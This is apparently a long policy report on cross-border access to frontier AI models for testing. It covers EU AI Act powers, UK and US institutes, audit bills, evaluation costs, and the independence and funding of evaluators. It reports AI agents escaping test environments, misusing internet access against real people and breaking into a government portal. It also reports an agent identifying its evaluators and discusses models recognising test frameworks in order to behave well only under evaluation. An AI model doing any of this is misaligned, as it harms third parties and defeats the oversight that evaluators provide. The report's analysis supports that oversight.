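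People in these countries can suffer the effects of a model that their governments had no part in testing, as can people in richer countries far from the main developers. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Early access might not have prevented this, since OpenAI's own staff had access and didn't prevent it. But a government has a strong claim to know how a model behaves when the victims are in its country, even if it has no record of testing.

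### Technical problems and refusals

Few of these changes had a technical cause. The clearest exception is Anthropic's July halt to external cyber evaluations, which was caused by a specific fault and applied to evaluators from every country. AISI ran into a smaller technical problem with GPT-6 Astra. Up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, which would make it harder to monitor the model by reading them.

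The June order mixed the two kinds of cause. A jailbreak is a technical fault, and tighter safeguards are a technical remedy. But a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so restricting the models by nationality could at most reduce the number of people able to use the jailbreak. The settlement also gave the US government more early access, which has no obvious connection with repairing safeguards.

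The other changes were decisions about permission. OpenAI chose to offer the EU a model in May. ENISA's access took months because Anthropic, the Commission and the White House had to agree on terms. By September, AISI had already shown with GPT-6 Astra that it could test an unreleased American model from Britain. It lost access to the next ones for reasons unrelated to its computers or connection, so Narayan lobbied Washington.

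## Who can demand access across a border

Narayan had to lobby Washington because British law gives AISI no right to test a model. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand access to test a general-purpose AI model and to fine a developer that refuses, even if the developer's offices, servers and staff are all in the United States.

A government generally can't enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in 1927, in a dispute over a collision between French and Turkish ships. European Commission officials therefore can't force their way into an office in San Francisco, but the EU can set conditions for doing business in Europe. A developer that puts a model on the EU market has duties under the EU AI Act wherever it trained the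 model. If it has no base in the EU, it generally has to appoint a representative there to deal with the AI Office.

### From a letter to the weights

The Commission would normally start by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request information to check a developer's compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and list the information it wants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a developer risks a fine if it ignores the request or sends incomplete or misleading answers.

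*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself after consulting a board of member states. It can do so either when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Investigating a systemic risk doesn't require a failed request for information, so in an emergency the AI Office could go almost straight to testing. The Commission can ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

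The Commission set out what this could mean in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access can include:

- an API
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
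- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

This access is at least as deep as AL3, the deepest access level described earlier. But the access has to suit the purpose of the test, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights just to test whether a model discriminates between job applicants.

The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so a developer can't comply by providing an API that is too slow to use. It can make the developer stop logging the Commission's tests where secrecy requires this. Both powers conflict with the earlier security advice to slow connections down and log evaluators' sessions. If the Commission used these powers, it would have to take over some of the work of guarding the model.

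Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions a right to enter a developer's premises or interview its staff. EU competition law, by contrast, lets Commission officials search company offices in Europe. "Internal access" could perhaps include a desk at the developer's headquarters, but the rules mainly cover technical means, and developers normally send documents digitally. The EU therefore has a legal right to deep remote access, and could demand records of safety meetings, but it would probably need the developer's agreement to work on site or attend those meetings.

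### Who tests for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model for it. It can hire them through an open call or an ordinary tender, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The implementing regulation sets no nationality requirement. Working outside Europe doesn't rule someone out either, since the panel already includes Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

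Independence may be harder to show. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with OpenAI. These agreements don't automatically disqualify them, but the organisations with the most experience of frontier models are likely to have the most ties to explain. A university group that has only studied open-weight models could show its independence more easily. Experts must also have adequate security, which favours larger organisations, as do developers' own requirements.

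### What refusal costs

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

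The Commission can also order corrective measures. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

None of these powers lets the Commission take a model that a developer won't hand over. The strongest lets it keep the model out of Europe, which protects European customers but doesn't help the Commission learn more about what the model can do.

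A developer that leaves the EU can still face a fine for what it did there. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. The Commission then has another five years to collect. But collecting would be difficult if the company had no assets left in Europe, because American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other governments' penalties.

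A developer could also keep its most dangerous model off the European market from the start. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, considers a model that nobody in the EU can buy but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems, and finds it unclear whether the Act would apply. A model that the AI Office has no clear right to examine could therefore harm the people the Act is meant to protect.

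### The first four months

On 24 August, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

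According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

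The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

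The public record therefore shows that the Commission has asked questions but has not yet used its power to test a model. In May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that once the powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access, as LaCasse reports. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the powers began, but through negotiations that had started in May. Washington's decision to ease its own limits helped, and the prospect of a legal demand may have helped too, though it's hard to say which mattered more.

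### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The planned proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model that a developer is still testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the agent incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think it doesn't apply to these incidents.

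A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise during a model's development.

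The answer matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission would have a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Under the official's reading, the EU could investigate after an escape, but the AI Office couldn't inspect a test environment beforehand to check whether a model could escape. The Article 55 argument is more useful for preventing accidents, but the developers are likely to contest it.

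### The Code of Practice's terms

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers tests by outside evaluators, whom the developer chooses and who can be foreign. OpenAI already uses British and Israeli testers. Under Article 92, however, the Commission chooses the experts it appoints.

Signatories to the code commit to giving evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it, according to Charnock and colleagues. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the code doesn't specify when each standard applies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the three correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If so, one developer could let evaluators do little more than prompt the model and read its answers, another could give them access to its model's internals,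 and both could claim to comply. Signatories also have to finish a full systemic risk assessment two weeks before they release a model in the EU, according to CMS.

A developer can ignore the code if it shows that it meets the Act's requirements another way, so the code is more of a benchmark than a right an evaluator can enforce. An evaluator that gets three days, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra, can complain to the AI Office, but the developer's promise isn't a contract with the evaluator. The AI Office could use its powers to ask the developer why three days was enough.

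### Britain and the United States

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set standards for British audit firms, which the national accreditation body could then certify. They want British firms to do the audits for some uses in critical infrastructure. This could give Britain some influence as a customer, since a power company can refuse to buy a model that no certified auditor has tested. But they don't propose giving AISI a right of access, and their plan wouldn't get it a model before release.

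The United States has the developers on its own territory, so it doesn't face the same enforcement problem, but it has little federal law that compels an audit. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

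Some states have gone further. Illinois has passed SB 315, a law on annual outside audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also publish how they use outside assessors, but SB 53 itself doesn't require them to hire an auditor. CMS notes that fines under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation and calls this "hardly a major disincentive". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

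The most ambitious American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and would add two kinds of outside check for the bigger ones:

| | Annual audit | Continuing verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
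| Question | Does the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Do its framework, management and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |

The second check is more demanding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted materials and records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, fines for one violation would take 600 days to reach $600 million, so the EU's maximum fine would initially be a bigger threat to a large company.

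The bill defines a verifier as an organisation "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which doesn't by itself exclude foreign organisations. But a foreign firm's chances of getting a licence would depend heavily on rules that the Commerce Department would write within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The full audit reports would go to federal officials and to state attorneys general who opted in. Foreign regulators would get only the redacted public version.

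OpenAI supports the proposal for mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may also support it because the bill would override most state rules on frontier safety, including those in Illinois. If Congress weakened the audit requirements but kept the override, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

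| Arrangement | Who audits | Can foreign auditors take part? | Power to compel access | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | Apparently yes | Yes, by technical means | In force; information requests sent |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | Yes | No | Signed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK | AISI | AISI is itself foreign to most developers | No | Voluntary agreements |
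| White House accord | An external auditor | Not clear | No | Signed in September |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor | Not clear | Audit required by law | Passed |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Depends on licensing rules | Yes | In committee in September |

### A large market against a home government

Supporters of the EU's approach argue that developers will open their models because they can't afford to lose European customers. Suppose a developer makes 15% of its sales in the EU. The maximum fine would cost it 3% of its worldwide sales once, while leaving would cost it 15% every year. It would probably pay a fine before it left, and if it expected only one fine, it might prefer paying to handing over its weights. The EU's threat to keep the developer's models off the market is much stronger than the threat of a fine.

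In the best precedent, China agreed to PCAOB inspections after the United States threatened to stop trading in Chinese companies' shares. The risk of losing access to a large market persuaded the Chinese government as well as the companies.

The EU is in a weaker position. American investors could put their money elsewhere, but Europe has no developer that can match the leading American ones. If the Commission banned the best model for finding security flaws, European banks would lose a defence, and attackers elsewhere might still have the model. A ban would also hurt the many European businesses that build on American models. Developers know this and may doubt that the Commission would carry out a threat to ban their models.

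A developer's home government can also forbid what the EU demands. The June order showed that the US government can cut off foreigners' access to a model within days, and a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt AISI's access in September. If the US banned access that the EU demanded, a developer would almost certainly obey the US, which can prosecute its executives. Bloomberg reports that the planned EU proceedings could increase tensions with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

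The FRONTIER Act would limit this power a little. Only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could also challenge the order in court. But these limits would apply only to restrictions based on such a risk, so a president who wanted to keep a model from foreigners for commercial or diplomatic reasons could try to use other laws or ask the developer to withhold it.

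On the evidence so far, a large market gives a regulator influence over a company as long as the company's home government stays out of the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions, and there's no sign that the US government tried to stop them. A demand for the weights of an unreleased model would be a much harder test of that influence.

A smaller country has less leverage. If Kenya accounts for 0.1% of a developer's sales, the developer could leave the Kenyan market and lose little revenue. Kenya could ask to see the EU's test results, but the Commission and its experts have to keep the developer's business secrets confidential. Kenya might therefore learn that a model had failed a test without learning enough to repeat the test.

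## Where evaluation skill, money and computing are, and what their concentration does

To repeat one of the EU's tests, Kenya would need the EU's full results, people who can build the test, and money to run it. An evaluator who already has a developer's permission also needs such people and money.

### Five months to build, $168 to run

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks). Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* adds that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it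 and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI used earlier in the year, simulated a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no planted route for the attacker to find. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details, and was given only its objective, which was to take control of the Windows machines in the research division.

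GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

At the median cost per successful run, all 23 would have cost about $6,700. Four specialists working on the range full time for five months, at $150,000 a year each, would have cost $250,000, about 37 times as much. The real team may have been larger or smaller, but paying specialists to design the test almost certainly cost much more than running the models on it.

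People who can design these evaluations are also hard to find. In a talk titled *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says it moved to cyber ranges after finding limitations in "capture the flag" tests, in which a model solves a single hacking puzzle. The speaker also explains that few ranges suit this kind of evaluation because a designer has to know both how real companies defend their networks and how AI agents behave, and few people do.

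AISI is good at designing evaluations, but it misconfigured a router in this one, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. It also had to turn off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. The simulation had no human defenders, and its network was smaller and tidier than most companies' networks. The result is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on real companies than the headlines suggested, though AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it has shown.

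The test also became outdated quickly. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did the first time AISI used the test. Two models now have perfect scores, so the success rate can no longer show which is better or whether their successor has improved. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI has enough staff to replace a test that took five months and was solved immediately, but a university group probably couldn't do that much work twice.

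An evaluator who borrowed the finished range would still need computers and time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. With the three days of access that Apollo Research had before that model's release, she could finish only one such run on each copy of the range, so she would need 11 copies running at once to match AISI's 11 runs.

She would also need to let each run continue long enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. Its fastest run cost about $50, so it probably used around 22 million. If she stopped every run at 10 million tokens to save money, she would probably see no successes and report that the model couldn't break in. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its earlier ranges, and the model was still making progress at that limit.

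### The price of testing agents

Other tests of agents vary widely in price. An agent works in many steps, and at each step the program sends the model the full record so far, so about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction finance, were input. Running its 40 tasks five times each would cost about $35 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $57 on Claude Opus 4.8, and it cost less than $3 on open-weight models. The whole exercise used about 10 million tokens, a seventh of the number used in a median run through Zero Energy.

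Longer tasks cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems, cost more than $2,200 on the most expensive of three frontier models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, has cost as much as $2,829 before discounts for repeated text.

The choice of model affects the cost of an audit most. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents on Earth systems and natural hazards, running Claude Fable 5 cost $3,272 and running DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 on the main measure and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 74. An auditor could therefore test the cheaper model 74 times for the price of testing the expensive one once. This helps explain why the independent teams described earlier tested small models.

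A university group might have a budget of $300,000 a year. Running *EarthVerse*, a single test on one subject, once on each of its three most expensive models would cost $8,505, or about 3% of that budget. Running it five times on each, to see how much the results vary, would cost about 14%.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) argues that these costs have changed who can evaluate AI. It cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison for which a Princeton University team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine tests. Each run cost less than $2, so the total comes mostly from the number of models and tests covered. In another comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how researchers set up the agent, so a team that knows how to set agents up cheaply can run many more tests on the same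 budget.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the cost of testing strains small research groups, and it linked the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis to their capital for testing many models. Academic comparisons are hard to keep going. Princeton University's *HAL* team says on its page that it has paused adding new models to the leaderboard.

Researchers are looking for ways to spend less on evaluation. *EarlyEval* tries to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop early. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* looks for a smaller set of tasks that ranks agents in the same order as the full set, though it warns that most of its data covers few agents, which limits how reliably the tasks can be chosen. AISI has released a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough.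 To measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs about 96 runs if the true rate is 50%, but only about 35 if it is 90%. The savings are therefore largest on tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

These methods work best for comparing overall scores. An evaluator looking for a rare and dangerous action near the end of a long run could miss it by stopping early.

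### Who has the staff and budgets

AISI is by far the richest public evaluator. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called AISI's testing team the biggest at any government-backed AI body.

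It is also growing. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which is nearly two years of its usual budget.

CAISI, which tests models for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

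The earlier estimate for a basic outside audit was $300,000 to $600,000. If CAISI spent its whole budget on such audits, it could pay for 17 to 33 a year. AISI's regular budget, about $89 million at October's exchange rate, would pay for roughly 150 to 300. Neither institute spends its money this way, but the comparison gives an idea of how much more AISI can do.

Money doesn't translate directly into access, as a comparison of seven evaluators shows:

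| Evaluator | Where | Type | What it could examine in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK | Government institute | OpenAI's newest models without cyber safeguards |
| CAISI | US | Government centre | Models before release, under voluntary agreements |
| AI Office | EU, in Brussels | Regulator | Documents so far, with a legal power to demand models |
| METR | US | Nonprofit | Internal models and records at several developers |
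| Apollo Research | UK | Private evaluator | GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI's training from inside the company |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Singapore | Government institute | A small Google model, through prompts and answers |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Australia | Government institute | Research findings that AISI shares with it |

The last two entries describe known arrangements and may be incomplete. METR and Apollo Research have seen far more of a developer's internal workings than Singapore's institute has, although neither represents a government.

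Location still matters a little for the public bodies. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, which puts some of its staff near the developers and makes it easier to hire from those companies. Most national institutes would have to choose between opening such an office and hiring more testers at home.

### What the institutes share

The network of AI institutes that governments launched in 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mainly share methods. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice for evaluations, according to UK AISI. A joint exercise the year before tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information, to improve how the institutes run such tests.

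Shared methods help an institute that has staff but little experience. It can learn from others how to phrase a task, how many times to repeat it and how to check an automatic grader. But sharing methods doesn't give the institute access to a model to test. AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart, for example, covers best practice and research findings.

The agreement that Britain and the United States made in April 2024 went further, providing for joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models. By the end of that year, the two countries' institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This kind of agreement spreads the ability to audit much more than a meeting about methods does, but both of these governments already had good access.

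UK AISI and CAISI have since tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes the tests, which included ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

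### How far free tools help

In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework for writing and running tests, which may be the most widely useful thing it has given other evaluators. Without it, an auditor has to write her own program to send prompts to each provider, let the model use tools, record every step and grade the results. Inspect supplies these parts, and a companion library contains dozens of finished tests that she can run on a new model without designing anything.

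Researchers outside government have built on Inspect. *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, uses Inspect because it works with many providers and tools, keeps useful logs, and has a growing set of compatible tests. The project added its own leaderboard software, which calculates costs from a fixed list of prices so that a provider's later price cut doesn't make a newer agent look more efficient.

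AISI has released more since then, including tools for isolating agents from other computers and for reading records of the agents' work. In June 2026, it published parts of its own research software as an "Engineering Playbook". These releases should save a new institute a lot of programming. If Inspect and its companion tools saved one engineer six months, that would be worth about $75,000 at the salary used above.

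Free frameworks and public tests don't reduce the other costs much. The Cameroon team limited itself to six models partly because of API fees, and auditors who use a free framework still pay the same price for the same tokens. They also still need native speakers who can judge an answer in Yoruba, or a Zero Energy. Public tests lose value as developers study them, and models may be trained on them, so an auditor who uses only the free library is likely to miss new problems.

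Evaluators can buy some of what the free tools lack. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios that the company hosts and manages, and quotes AISI thanking the company for its work on earlier ranges. An institute with money but no range designers could start testing much sooner by buying such scenarios, though it would still need someone who could tell whether the range was any good.

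New institutes can gain experience on open-weight models too. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A team in Nairobi or São Paulo can practise on models not far behind the frontier if it can pay for the hardware. It can also publish its results, which a developer might consider when it next chooses testers.

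### What a large institute can do

A big team can put different kinds of specialist on one problem. OpenAI credits CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent to a team with expertise in both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agent security. Specialists in only one field might have missed it.

Secure facilities also favour large organisations because they take a lot of work to run, as UK AISI's record shows. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation that compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the agents misused it in a small number of runs.

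AISI then stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluation work around the start of October. AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered the design of its tests and the networks around them. Several teams worked on these changes with help from the NCSC. A group of four people would have had to stop everything else to do the same work, and most small groups have no national cybersecurity agency to help them.

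AISI's size did not prevent the accident, but it did give the institute the means to investigate the problem and rebuild.

Concentration also makes it easier for developers to trust evaluators with risky models. AISI received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards, and few developers would give such a version to a dozen institutes at once. If a developer will share its riskiest version with only two or three outside evaluators, it makes sense for them to be skilled.

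### When three evaluators make the same mistake

The main technical argument for having more evaluators is that one may catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how much the evaluators differ.

Suppose three evaluators test the same model, and each misses a particular flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose that half the time all three rely on the same method, and then either all find the flaw or all miss it. The chance that everyone misses it becomes:

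0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% ≈ 16%

In this example, sharing a method half the time makes it six times as likely that every evaluator misses the flaw. The calculation assumes that the shared method is as good as the separate ones, that the evaluators are fully independent the rest of the time, and that one report is enough to get the flaw fixed. The rates are invented, and real evaluators would share some methods and not others.

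Increasing the number of evaluators from three to ten lowers the chance that they all miss the flaw only from 16% to 15%, because they share a method and it can fail for all of them at once. Adding a different kind of evaluator helps much more, even if that evaluator is less skilled. Two of the original evaluators would both miss the flaw 19.5% of the time. Adding a newcomer who missed half of all flaws but worked entirely independently would lower that to about 10% (0.195 × 0.5), compared with 16% if the third evaluator were more skilled but shared the others' method.

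The same calculation can favour concentration. If pooling all the money in one institute reduced its miss rate to 10%, that institute would do better than the three evaluators with a shared method, but still worse than three independent ones. More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound models, three independent evaluators will together wrongly flag about 14% of them.

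Evaluators described as independent have shared more than that word suggests. Two governments' institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, but a mistake in ExploitBench would have affected both, so their assessment is closer to one test than two.

Princeton's leaderboard shows more clearly how one choice can distort a result. The team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. The model did far better with an updated scaffold that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and better still after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. Anyone relying on the original scaffold would have underestimated the model in the same way.

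The router error in Zero Energy could have spread similarly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models unintentionally began as if they had already broken in. If three institutes had run copies of the range, they would all have started the models in the wrong place and got matching results. A second team that built its own range might have got a different result and looked for the reason.

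Inspect could create a similar weakness, because so many evaluators use it. A model that learned to recognise it might behave well for all of them. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside an isolated part of its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed some of the institute's recent activity. There is no public case of a model behaving well because it recognised Inspect, and the effort saved by sharing a platform is probably worth the risk as long as some evaluators use something else.

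### Languages and harms that get less attention

If all three evaluators test only in English, they will almost certainly all miss a flaw that appears only in Yoruba, however skilled they are at English tests.

AISI's work covers many subjects, including persuasion, fraud, flattery, child sexual abuse material, and cyber and biological weapons, but languages get less attention. Only one of the summaries on its blog up to late November 2026 mentions testing in several languages. That project, RealityTest, used five languages to test whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The summaries are about a sentence each, so they may leave out other multilingual work, but they give a fair idea of AISI's priorities.

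OpenAI says CAISI's tests of its models cover cyber, chemical and biological risks and other national security matters. A government can reasonably begin with attacks that could kill many of its citizens, but two institutes with similar priorities will tend to leave similar gaps. Ethnic insults in Nigerian Pidgin are unlikely to be a high priority for either institute, though they could do serious damage during a Nigerian election.

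The people who found those faults had little money and no special access. Anyanwu and colleagues had the local knowledge to write the requests and native speakers to read the answers. Both would be expensive for AISI to acquire for every language. Singapore's institute also wrote its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A small grant to a team like one of these could therefore reduce a developer's blind spots more than another round of tests by an evaluator the developer already uses.

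### Who pays the evaluators

Private evaluators can depend on developers for income as well as permission. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it could lose future work after a severe report. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it relied on API credits from OpenAI. Neither fact shows that money changed a conclusion. The METR investigators admitted that they softened some wording with future access in mind, which suggests that wanting to be invited back can influence a report even without a fee.

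Suppose a developer gives an evaluator $400,000 in credits to use computers that would otherwise sit idle. This costs the developer much less than $400,000, but the evaluator would have had to pay the full price. The evaluator can use the credits only on that developer's models, not for wages or rent. The credits can also run out before the work is finished, unless both sides agree on the amount before it starts.

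Public bodies accept credits too. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have promised £200 million in credits for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, twice what the government is putting in. The lab is separate from AISI, and its main task is to detect and track biological threats. If it had to report that one of those companies' models had made such threats worse, it would be criticising a company that supplied much of its computing.

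AISI's core funding comes from the government, so it is better protected from this problem than any private evaluator is. It still needs developers to share their models, and it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Many of its senior staff used to work at the companies it tests. They know where to look for faults, but some may hope to return. The usual remedies are to disclose such ties and to keep people from judging a recent employer's work.

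CAISI's difficulty is that it depends on politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says that three senior officials were due to move there. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and a White House official justified the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

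There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but outsiders cannot check because the centre has stopped publishing its reports. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a capable examiner and also prefer one that reports privately to a friendly government.

### When an institute stops

The reliability of a concentrated system depends on its main members, and in 2026 several of them stopped part of their work. CAISI had stopped publishing its results, and Congress began asking why in August. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations after its accident that same month. In late September, before it had fully recovered, it also lost early access to new American models for 17 days. Princeton stopped adding new models to its public comparison of agents.

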